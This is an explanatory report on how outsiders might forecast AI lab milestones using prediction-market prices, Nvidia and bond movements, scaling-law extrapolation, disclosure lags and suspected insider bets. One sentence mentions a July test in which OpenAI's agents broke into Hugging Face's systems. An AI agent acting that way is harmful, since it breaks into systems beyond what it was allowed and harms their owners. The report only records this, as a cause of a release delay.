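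OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and said ordinary subscribers would follow over the coming days (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). If subscribers had access by the middle of the month, the two August prices score 0.08 and 0.17. The July price scores 0.05, better than the August price for the same deadline. Traders knew more in August, but OpenAI's warning had given them good reason to become less confident, and the release came anyway. Both models came out, so these few forecasts can't show how often events priced at 75% fail to happen.

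### A launch that lowered OpenAI's price

The Polymarket contract on the best AI model of August 2025 drew $7.5 million in trades. Under its rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner was the company with the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard, with style correction off, at noon Eastern time on 31 August. Ties were broken alphabetically by company name, so Google would beat OpenAI.

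GPT-5 took first place on that leaderboard when it launched on 7 August, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5*. But OpenAI's price fell and Google's rose. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the launch, attributes the apparent contradiction to these rules, because the site displayed scores with the style correction on by default.

*Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes Foster McCoy, a day trader who noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. He bet $4,500 that Google's Gemini would be the best AI that month, and made $10,000 within a few hours as others came to agree with him. If the $10,000 was profit on that stake alone, each contract rose to at least 3.2 times what he had paid. A contract is never worth more than $1, so he would have paid 31 cents or less for each.

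According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, traders had expected GPT-5 to lead even under the contract's rules, so the fall in OpenAI's price was evidence that the model was weaker than expected. But McCoy's account suggests that the earlier price was higher partly because some traders had misunderstood what they were betting on. The price chart alone could not show whether traders were disappointed with the model or had belatedly understood the rules.

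Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* records that the contract resolved in Google's favor. It also lists some traders' purchases of "Yes" on OpenAI at 16 to 52 cents. All of these paid nothing, even though an OpenAI model led the default leaderboard.

A Kalshi spokesperson told PYMNTS for *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* that the exchange's markets were "extremely efficient". In an efficient market, prices already reflect public information, so nobody can profit by reading it more carefully. McCoy did profit this way, using information that anyone could have looked up. Prices may have become efficient again within hours, but an outsider who checked them before then would have been misled.

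Later contracts show how narrow such a price can be. On 13 October 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month and Anthropic 23%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Meta's chance rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models. OpenAI's was below 1%, less than six weeks after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. If the contract kept the rules of August 2025, that figure reflected only how likely traders thought OpenAI was to lead a vote among Arena's visitors on one day, not what Astra could do.

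Market prices also depend on the settlement date. In mid-August 2026, Lance! reported that Kalshi had Claude at 66.2% to be the best AI at the end of the year, with ChatGPT at 14.5% and Grok at 9.4%. Two months later, Google was the clear favourite in Polymarket's market for October. Both prices could be reasonable, since a new model released in November could change which AI is best by the end of the year.

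### DeepSeek and Nvidia

Most leading labs were not publicly traded when they announced their best-known results, so investors who wanted to bet on AI bought shares in suppliers, above all Nvidia, which designs the chips used for most AI training. A supplier's share price reflects what investors think a result means for its sales, and that depends on much besides the result.

Share prices can take weeks to react to public information about AI, as they did with DeepSeek. In December 2024 the Chinese lab published a report on its V3 model, which it said had cost about $5.6 million in computing time for the final training run. That was very little for a model near the level of its American competitors. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, with a paper on how it was trained. American exchanges were closed that day, and Nvidia's shares ended the week slightly higher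 than they had started it. On Monday 27 January they fell by about 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of the company's value, and on Tuesday they rose by about 9%.

One explanation is that the information was public but few investors had understood it. Over the weekend before the fall, DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's American download chart and the press covered its low cost widely, so even fund managers who had never read a technical report could have noticed it. This explanation fits the timing well, but it implies that the share price of one of the world's most closely watched companies can take a month to reflect a published result.

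Another possibility is that V3 alone was not enough to move prices. Investors may have seen a cheaply trained ordinary chatbot as a curiosity, while R1, which anyone could download, showed that the same lab could approach OpenAI's reasoning models. This helps explain why prices did not fall in December, but not why four days of trading passed between R1's release and the fall.

On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, most of which would need chips. The gains in Nvidia's share price from this news could easily have hidden a small loss of confidence because of DeepSeek.

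Investors also have to guess what other investors will do. An investor who understood R1 on 21 January might still have kept her shares if she thought nobody else was worried. Once the app led the download chart, she knew that others had noticed, and that they knew she had too. Many funds held the same shares, so early sales could force more. The partial recovery on Tuesday fits this account, since prices can fall too far when investors try to sell before each other.

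Other news that weekend, such as a dispute over tariffs, is a weaker explanation for the fall. Shares in makers of AI chips and companies that sell power to data centres fell sharply on the Monday, while Apple's rose. That pattern suggests investors changed their minds about spending on AI rather than about trade or the economy. We can't tell from it which of the remaining explanations is right, and several could be true at once.

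Even with the timing settled, the size of the fall would be hard to interpret. Suppose an investor thinks Nvidia would lose half its value if other labs could copy cheap training. A 17% fall then means that she has raised the probability of this by 34 percentage points. Or she may be certain that cheap training will spread but expect it to reduce Nvidia's value by only 17%. She could also argue that cheaper AI will have more uses and increase demand for chips, in which case the shares should have risen on the same news.

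*GPT-5s Are Alive* notes that Nvidia's shares hardly moved when GPT-5 came out. Perhaps investors already expected a model of that quality, or they thought it wouldn't change how many chips labs would buy. An outsider can't infer from a flat share price that a result was unimportant, or even that it was expected.

Traders have created substitutes for shares in private labs. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed two such prices after the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A contract that tracks the company's expected value at its first share sale fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. The implied chance of a valuation above $500 billion during 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. These prices reflect the value of the whole company, so they have the same weakness as Nvidia's shares. Either a better model or a favourable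 court ruling would raise them.

### Interest rates and transformative AI

Bond prices might reveal whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that this expectation should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Borrowers must then offer a higher rate to find lenders. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they don't expect to be alive to spend the money.

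The textbook version of the argument is

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer. With ρ = 1%, δ = 0, γ = 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 10%, the rate would be 11%. A yearly extinction risk of one percentage point would add one point.

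*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses market prices as evidence that transformative AGI is not near. AI that could do most human work would be the most valuable technology in history, so investors who expected it soon should already have driven up interest rates and the share prices of companies that would benefit. On this view, ordinary interest rates mean that investors think its near arrival is unlikely.

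Inferring expectations about AI from interest rates works only if investors have thought about the question and acted on their answer. The inference also treats everyone as one average person, but a worker who expects AI to take her job may save more, which pushes rates down. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates for reasons unrelated to AI.

Even if the formula were exactly right, we could not use a yield to work out when a particular result will arrive. With the numbers above and no extinction risk, a 30-year bond yields 3% if growth stays at 2%, and about 8.3% if investors are sure that growth will jump to 10% in ten years. If investors think the two cases are equally likely, the bond's price is the average of its prices in each case, about 41 cents and 8 cents per dollar repaid, and the resulting yield is 4.7%. The yield would also be 4.7% if investors were certain that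 growth would jump in about 24 years. We could not tell from the yield which of these beliefs investors held, and neither belief would help us predict which lab will reach some benchmark score next spring.

Changes in bond yields on particular days might be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) compared yields on ordinary US government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds before and after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields moved considerably around the releases, mainly on long-term bonds. On average, they fell and stayed lower for weeks.

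This fall is the opposite of what the simple argument predicts if each release was good news about AI. Using a standard model of how consumption affects bond prices, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to see extreme outcomes, including extinction and an end to scarcity, as less likely. Greater uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the fall.

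A release can lower expectations when investors had hoped for more, so the finding does not show that they considered AI unimportant. It also comes from a small number of releases over two years, and in any period of several weeks bond investors react to news about inflation and central banks. The larger problem for predicting a lab's next result is that these yields moved after the public had seen the model, so at most they reflect how investors interpreted a result that already existed.

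### Can careful forecasters beat the price?

Event contracts are the most direct of these prices, so an outsider has to decide whether to trust her own forecast or the market's. The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues' test of how well people and language models forecast, though its questions cover general events, not AI labs specifically. Half are "market questions" taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND. The rest concern official statistics and similar data.

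In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, makes forecasts with several models and uses another model to combine their reasoning. Such a system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions for the first time.

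The p-values, which measure how likely chance is to produce differences this large between equally accurate forecasters, were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than a clear AI lead. It also warns that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

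Matching superforecasters is less impressive if both groups could start from the market price. Forecasters on market questions saw that price as it stood ten days before the due date. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, tested 527 of these forecasters and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few among hundreds of forecasters with no real advantage will look good by luck.

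The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because it used the price on the day their forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price they had been shown. The newer price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Some of the 442 may therefore have lost because the newer price reflected information they didn't have. But copying the older price would still have scored at least as well as 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

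Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to clearly beating the market price. On 57 settled questions from July 2024, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, while the newer market price scored 0.100. The results for Cassi's system and the superforecasters are each statistically significant when considered alone. Dominus argues that considering each alone is fair because others had singled out both before the analysis. That is reasonable, but those others chose them for doing well on the same test, so luck may still have helped.

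The market price also accounts for much of the AI systems' apparent skill. ForecastBench ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price, and rated them on an index where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Most of them would have done better to copy the price exactly, which would have scored 70.9.

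An outsider forecasting a lab's next release should start from the market price when there is one, and depart from it only for a reason she can state. A misread rule is a good reason, as McCoy's bet showed. Forecasters on ForecastBench also did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. Contracts on two closely matched labs often trade near 50%, and they have far fewer traders than contracts on elections and wars, which make up most of a general test.

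## What do lab insiders know, and how long before the public?

Market prices can reflect only what traders know, and some of the most useful facts about a lab's next result are known only to its staff and testers. How much earlier they know than the public varies from fact to fact. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that its coming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, a conclusion the company had drawn the night before. The public learned of that conclusion within a day, but had to wait until September for the scores and even longer to try the model.

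### The private facts

The table lists the main kinds of inside knowledge and the step of a milestone (existence, publication or resolution) that each one informs.

| Private fact | Step it informs | When the public learned it, in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Size and schedule of a training run | Existence | Astra: size at launch, 3 September 2026 |
| Results of small trial runs | Existence | GPT-4: at launch, March 2023 |
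| Scores of an unreleased model | Existence | Astra's hacking tests: in outline on 7 August, in more detail on 1 September |
| Which tests the lab will publish, and with what settings | Publication and resolution | Astra: mostly at launch |
| Planned release date | Publication | Astra: "soon", two days before launch |
| Safety holds | Publication, or existence if training stops | Astra: 7 August |

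Knowing a training run's size is useful because outsiders have already worked out roughly what a given amount of compute can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of public models to estimate the scores that good training can reach. It estimates that a model pre-trained (taught to predict text) with 10²⁴ operations can reach 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

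Outsiders usually have only part of the information they need to work out a lab's compute. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said at launch that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) in Texas. The total compute depends heavily on how long they ran. If 100,000 chips each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a 30-day run would total 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations and a 120-day run about 10²⁷.

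An unreleased model's benchmark scores are the most direct evidence that a result exists, and a lab with privileged access to a benchmark, as OpenAI had to FrontierMath, can get them before anyone else. But a score also depends on how long the lab lets the model work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) raised the output limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points, with wide variation (±10.4). On software engineering tests, where the usual limits are already generous, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. An outsider could judge a model's ability correctly and still miss its published score on the exam by ten points because she didn't know what limit the lab would use.

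Even the lab's own numbers can change after publication. The day after Astra's launch, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of the model's scores and was still changing others. On 22 September, OpenAI also corrected scores on a medical test it had run with the wrong configuration, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model. Knowing the true score may not help if a contract settles on the figure published at launch.

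A safety hold usually delays publication, and OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra by shelving its planned release. A hold can also delay a model's creation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of the model and restarted the largest on 28 August. This mattered little for forecasting Astra's own release, but it may have been the most important private fact of the summer for forecasting its successor's scores by December.

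### Predicting a large run from small ones

Staff can also use small trial runs to predict the loss a model will reach in its full training run, even when that run has barely begun. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

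For GPT-4, OpenAI used the power law

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The engineers first train several small models with the recipe they plan to use for the large one. They measure each model's loss on text that was not in its training data, find the a, b and c that fit best, and then put the large run's compute into the formula.

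Here is the calculation with invented losses.

| Share of the full run's compute | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/100,000 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| 1/10,000 | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| Full run (forecast) | 1.52 | 0.52 |

The loss falls by 0.40 with the first tenfold increase in compute and by 0.32 with the second, which is 0.8 times as much. Under a power law, every tenfold increase multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor, so that part started at 0.40 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.00, which puts the floor at 1.00. After the first two increases, 1.28 remains above the floor. Four more reduce it to 1.28 × 0.8⁴ = 0.52, for a final loss of 1.52.

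The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.29 instead of 2.28, the same steps would give a final loss of 1.61, so extrapolation magnifies the error about eightfold. With more than three small models, the errors partly cancel.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code. It based the prediction on models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately in advance, so staff presumably lacked a forecast they could trust for earlier models.

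Nobody sets a milestone in units of loss, so OpenAI also tried to predict a score on HumanEval, the programming test. It used models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute and the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k).

Suppose the small models' typical pass rate on a group of problems is 10%, so the left side is 2.30, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by 0.6. A thousandfold increase then reduces it to 0.50, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 61%.

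OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI graphed, and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method needs problems that the small models sometimes solve, because it is hard to measure a pass rate close to zero. It is therefore least informative about tasks that no model can yet do, which outsiders most like to bet on.

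The report includes a task on which extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Where small runs mislead

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) later tested how often task scores follow such laws. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, 18 (39%) had scores that improved smoothly as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes of method could also change the results. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, the better of two training datasets became the worse one when the researchers measured loss on program code instead of web text.

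That 39% is not an estimate of how often a lab's forecasts succeed, because the models were far smaller than a leading lab's, and a lab can keep its data and test format fixed from the trial runs to the final one. It can also choose to forecast only the benchmarks whose scores scale predictably. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic finding, that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows training compute directly, with no need to predict loss first. Only a lab can find out which result holds for a given benchmark, because it can test its own models.

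An outsider also can't catch up by running small experiments herself, even though they now take little compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found power laws in models with just 4 million parameters, which take less than an hour to train on one GPU. But finding them required extensive tuning of settings such as the learning rate. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size gave no usable law, 64 gave a visible but imprecise one, and 256 gave an accurate one. Someone with a few GPUs and enough patience could do this, but she would learn the law for her own recipe, not Anthropic's. The researchers also advise against relying on the extrapolated number, since small errors compound, and they use small models mainly to decide which of two designs will work better at scale.

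Reinforcement learning is harder to predict, and it now accounts for much of what reasoning models can do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) noted that the field had no forecasting methods comparable to those for pre-training. It reported, from experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, that performance under stable training recipes follows an S-shaped curve, so short runs can predict longer ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves, one with a ceiling and one without, to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The curves looked almost the same up to step 200, but after that the one without a ceiling overestimated scores by a growing margin. Forecasts held up for mathematics, which the models had trained on, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

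OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute, while this forecast failed in places within a twofold increase. Unless labs have much better private forecasting methods, their staff probably know a reasoning model's final scores only once most of the training is over.

### How long the head start lasts

People often guess that labs' internal models are about six months ahead of public ones. One writer who extended METR's trend to the Mathematical Olympiad assumed this figure. The estimate may go back to GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and revisions before releasing that model.

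The disclosure lag is the time between a lab getting a result and the public learning of it. Labs rarely publish the date they got a result, so the table uses the nearest event for which they have given a date.

| Model | Event inside the lab | Public event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 195–225 days |
| o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model | No published date | Release, 12 September 2024 | Unknown |
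| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version available to staff, 24 February 2026 | System card and release to selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra: hacking ability | Conclusion reached, 6 August 2026 | Announcement, 7 August 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-6 Astra: the model | Tests in the days before 7 August 2026 | Release begins, 3 September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | No published date | 722 manuscripts, 6 October 2026, with the model still unreleased | Unknown |

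Only GPT-4 fits the guess. For o1-preview, we have little more than press reports from November 2023 about an OpenAI project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school mathematics problems. If Q* was the forerunner of o1-preview, part of the method existed nearly ten months before the release, but the finished model may not have existed yet.

The two models from 2026 had much shorter lags, though the starting events differ. Astra allows a closer comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, gives 6 August as the latest date on which the company collected training data. Training can't have ended before that, so OpenAI released Astra at most 28 days after training ended, compared with about seven months for GPT-4. The lag was probably shorter, since Sam Altman announced that training was complete on 1 September,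 according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. It was this short even though OpenAI had delayed the release for safety reasons.

The comparison makes the gap between Astra's training and release look somewhat too short, because "finished training" has changed its meaning. OpenAI went on improving GPT-4 for months after August 2022, so that date seems to mark the end of pre-training. We can only guess when Astra's pre-training ended. According to the EU form, OpenAI's web crawler gathered data until about May 2026. If those last pages went into pre-training, that stage ended no more than about four months before the release, still well under six months.

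Anthropic's earlier models show how much the choice of dates matters. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another in October, and he did not specify which he meant. The lag between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one.

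The same lag in days also creates a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. At METR's long-run pace, with the time horizon doubling every 196 days, GPT-4's lag of about 210 days would mean that internal models could handle tasks roughly twice as long as public models could. Mythos Preview's lag was 42 days, which at the faster pace of one doubling every 89 days would make those tasks 1.4 times as long. On these figures, both the lag and the gap in ability shrank. But if labs went back to a six-month lag at the faster pace, their internal models could handle tasks four times as long as the public ones.

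These lags all come from models that reached the public in some form, so they make labs look more open than they are. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview, so ordinary customers have no date for when they will get it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI would not release its Olympiad model for months, though it had announced the score within days of the exam. The mathematics manuscripts followed the same pattern. For such models, the lag was short or unknown if a question asked about a result, but had not yet ended if it asked about a release.

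Labs may come to keep more models to themselves. In *AI Researchers' Views*, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. One thought labs would build a large model, never release it, and use it to train the cheaper ones they sell. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and the habit of boasting to work against keeping models private.

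For a model that a lab is preparing to release in 2026, six months is too long an estimate of insiders' lead over the public. One or two months fits the dated cases better. The record has no evidence for estimating the lead on models that a lab does not plan to sell.

### What insiders don't know

Much of what insiders know is only days or weeks old. OpenAI's warning about Astra relied on tests from "the past few days", so nobody at the company could have known the results in late July. Insiders' knowledge of plans also goes out of date. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra was already a few weeks late by 1 September because OpenAI had paused work. Part of that pause followed a July test in which the company's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An employee who had seen the release schedule in early July would have confidently predicted the wrong release date.

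Most employees do not see everything their lab has. Noam Brown said the Olympiad result surprised many of OpenAI's researchers. Security rules have since narrowed access further. The Astra system card describes encrypted copies of the model, tighter access controls and a period of restricted use before more staff got access. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes just 24 hours of safety review before widespread internal use. From 24 February, a large share of Anthropic's staff may therefore have been insiders in the full sense. The number at OpenAI in August was probably smaller.

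People who can use a model may still misjudge it. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, some staff credited it with major research contributions, but Anthropic looked more closely and found that these claims did not hold up. An employee who had bet on a research milestone because her colleagues were excited would have lost the bet.

Lab employees have inside knowledge only of their own lab, so the people who know most about several labs at once may work at none of them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups for testing, including government bodies, and OpenAI's early testers for Astra's hacking abilities included the US government. A government tester could compare unreleased models from two labs, which no lab employee could do.

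### What labs have to disclose

System cards are still the main source for outsiders, and labs mostly publish them when they release the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observed that the public learns what a system can do at release or shortly afterwards, and that it was unclear whether labs tested internal systems as thoroughly as released ones. Cards now cover internal use, but unevenly. The Mythos Preview card gives the date staff got access, so the table can include it. Astra's card has a section on internal deployment but gives no start date.

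Risk reports can close the gap between insiders and the public earlier if they cover models that are still private. When Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, Anthropic's most recent risk report had covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. By August, the company was using a risk report to disclose an internal model stronger than its best public one. OpenAI's posts about Astra on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September did something similar. The second, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), disclosed a slowdown in training that outsiders could otherwise only have guessed at. OpenAI chose to publish these posts, and a company under more competitive pressure might not.

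The law requires less than this. The EU form for Astra is dated 2 September, the day before the release, so it gave forecasters almost no warning. It reports the amount of training text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three bands. Without a figure for tokens or parameters, an outsider can't calculate the training compute. The form is mainly useful in hindsight, for working out lags like those above.

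Models that stay inside a lab are harder to regulate. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a model internally without ever offering it to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is vague enough for a system already in use inside a company to escape the rules. It adds that regulators can't easily ask about systems they don't know exist.

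How a disclosure rule defines an internal model also matters to forecasters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) prefers to define internally deployed models by their use for privileged work, such as AI research, evaluation and maintaining the lab's own systems. It puts models that are merely unreleased in a separate category. This makes sense for safety, since a model with access to a lab's code can do more damage than one that sits unused. But a disclosure rule based on this definition could miss a finished model awaiting launch, which is the kind forecasters most want to know about.

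California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Delaney and Acharya also want labs to tell the US government more about their strongest internal systems, and want government testing to begin earlier in development. Such measures may well make AI safer, but they don't shorten the public's wait, and they add officials to the people who know a lab's results before the market does. By August, OpenAI had already voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

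## What do insider bets show about the value of private information?

People who know a lab's plans before the public can bet on them, and a few apparently have. The price they pay roughly measures the value of their knowledge, because it shows how likely everyone else already thought the event was. The evidence of insider betting on AI releases is limited to one dismissal and much suspicion. The two criminal cases involve bets on other subjects.

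### One dismissal and many suspicions

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, had told staff in an internal message, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades, so we don't know how much the bets made or whether they concerned a model.

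The other evidence about OpenAI comes from trading records. Polymarket's trades appear on a blockchain, a public ledger that identifies each account by a wallet address instead of a name. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched the ledger and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The bets included some on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and others on Sam Altman's job. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a new wallet bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded again.

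In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 wallets with no earlier trades bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a smaller case. In the week before 11 December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made a total of over $13,000. The public does not know who owned any of these wallets, and one person could have owned several.

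Prosecutors have given far more detail about a Google engineer, but he bet on search rankings. On 27 May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he looked up Google's "Year in Search" data in an internal tool before the company published it. It alleges that he then risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket contracts between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

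### From profit to price

A winning contract pays $1, so the return on a bet reveals what the buyer paid. If she gained a fraction R of her stake, the average price was

p = 1 / (1 + R).

Suppose someone bets $40,000 that a browser will launch and makes a 20% profit. She paid about 83 cents per $1 contract, so other traders already thought the launch was about 83% likely. Even if she was certain of it, her knowledge added only about 17 percentage points to that estimate.

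The same calculation works for the alleged Google trades and for a bet on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, describes a Polymarket user who staked $32,000 only hours before American forces captured Maduro and received $400,000. In April 2026 prosecutors charged an Army soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, alleging that he made more than $400,000 from bets on the operation (Justice Department, *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*). The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a forecaster who copied the price.

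| Bet | Stake | Gain | Average price | Points added by certainty | Brier score of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser launch (invented) | $40,000 | $8,000 | 83¢ | 17 | 0.03 |
| Google search rankings (alleged) | $2.75m | $1.2m | 70¢ | 30 | 0.09 |
| Maduro's fall | $32,000 | $368,000 | 8¢ | 92 | 0.85 |

The calculation assumes that the trader held every contract until it settled, and it gives only an average, which can hide a lot of variation. Entrepreneur's *A Google Engineer Used Confidential Search Data to Win $1.2 Million* reports that Spagnuolo's most lucrative bet was $381 on the singer D4vd becoming the year's most-searched person, when the market price implied a chance near zero. But if nearly all his contracts paid, an average price of 70 cents means that more than half of his money went on outcomes that already cost over 50 cents. For most of the money, then, the secret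 data he allegedly used confirmed what market prices already implied was likely.

We know how much the 13 wallets bet on the browser launch, but not how much they made. They would have made about $62,000 if they bought at 83 cents a contract, or over $720,000 if they bought at 30 cents. At the lower price, the private information would also have been far more useful to a forecaster.

An insider's profit is a poor measure of what she knew, because it also depends on how many contracts others will sell her. If traders offer only 1,000 contracts on a launch at 8 cents each, an employee who is certain of the launch can make only $920 at that price, even though her information would greatly change an outsider's forecast.

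Insiders often have little to gain by betting on a release just before it happens. Polymarket's price for GPT-5 was already 75% shortly before the launch, so a bettor who knew it was coming could gain only 25 points. An insider could have gained more by buying months earlier, but the suspected bets on the browser and GPT-5.2 came in the last few days. If insiders placed them, they may have waited because releases can be delayed.

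The Google case shows that early inside knowledge can be wrong. According to the complaint, as reported in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Spagnuolo first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then placed new bets after Google's internal data showed D4vd in the lead. Anyone who had copied his first bet would have backed the wrong name.

### What an outsider can infer from a trade

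Because Polymarket's ledger is public, an outsider can see a suspicious purchase before the event and change her forecast. Bayes' rule tells her by how much:

new odds = old odds × L,

where L is how many times likelier such a purchase is if the event is coming than if it is not. Suppose the price is 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. If L is 4, the odds become 12 to 7, or about 63%. If L is only 1.5, they become 4.5 to 7, or about 39%.

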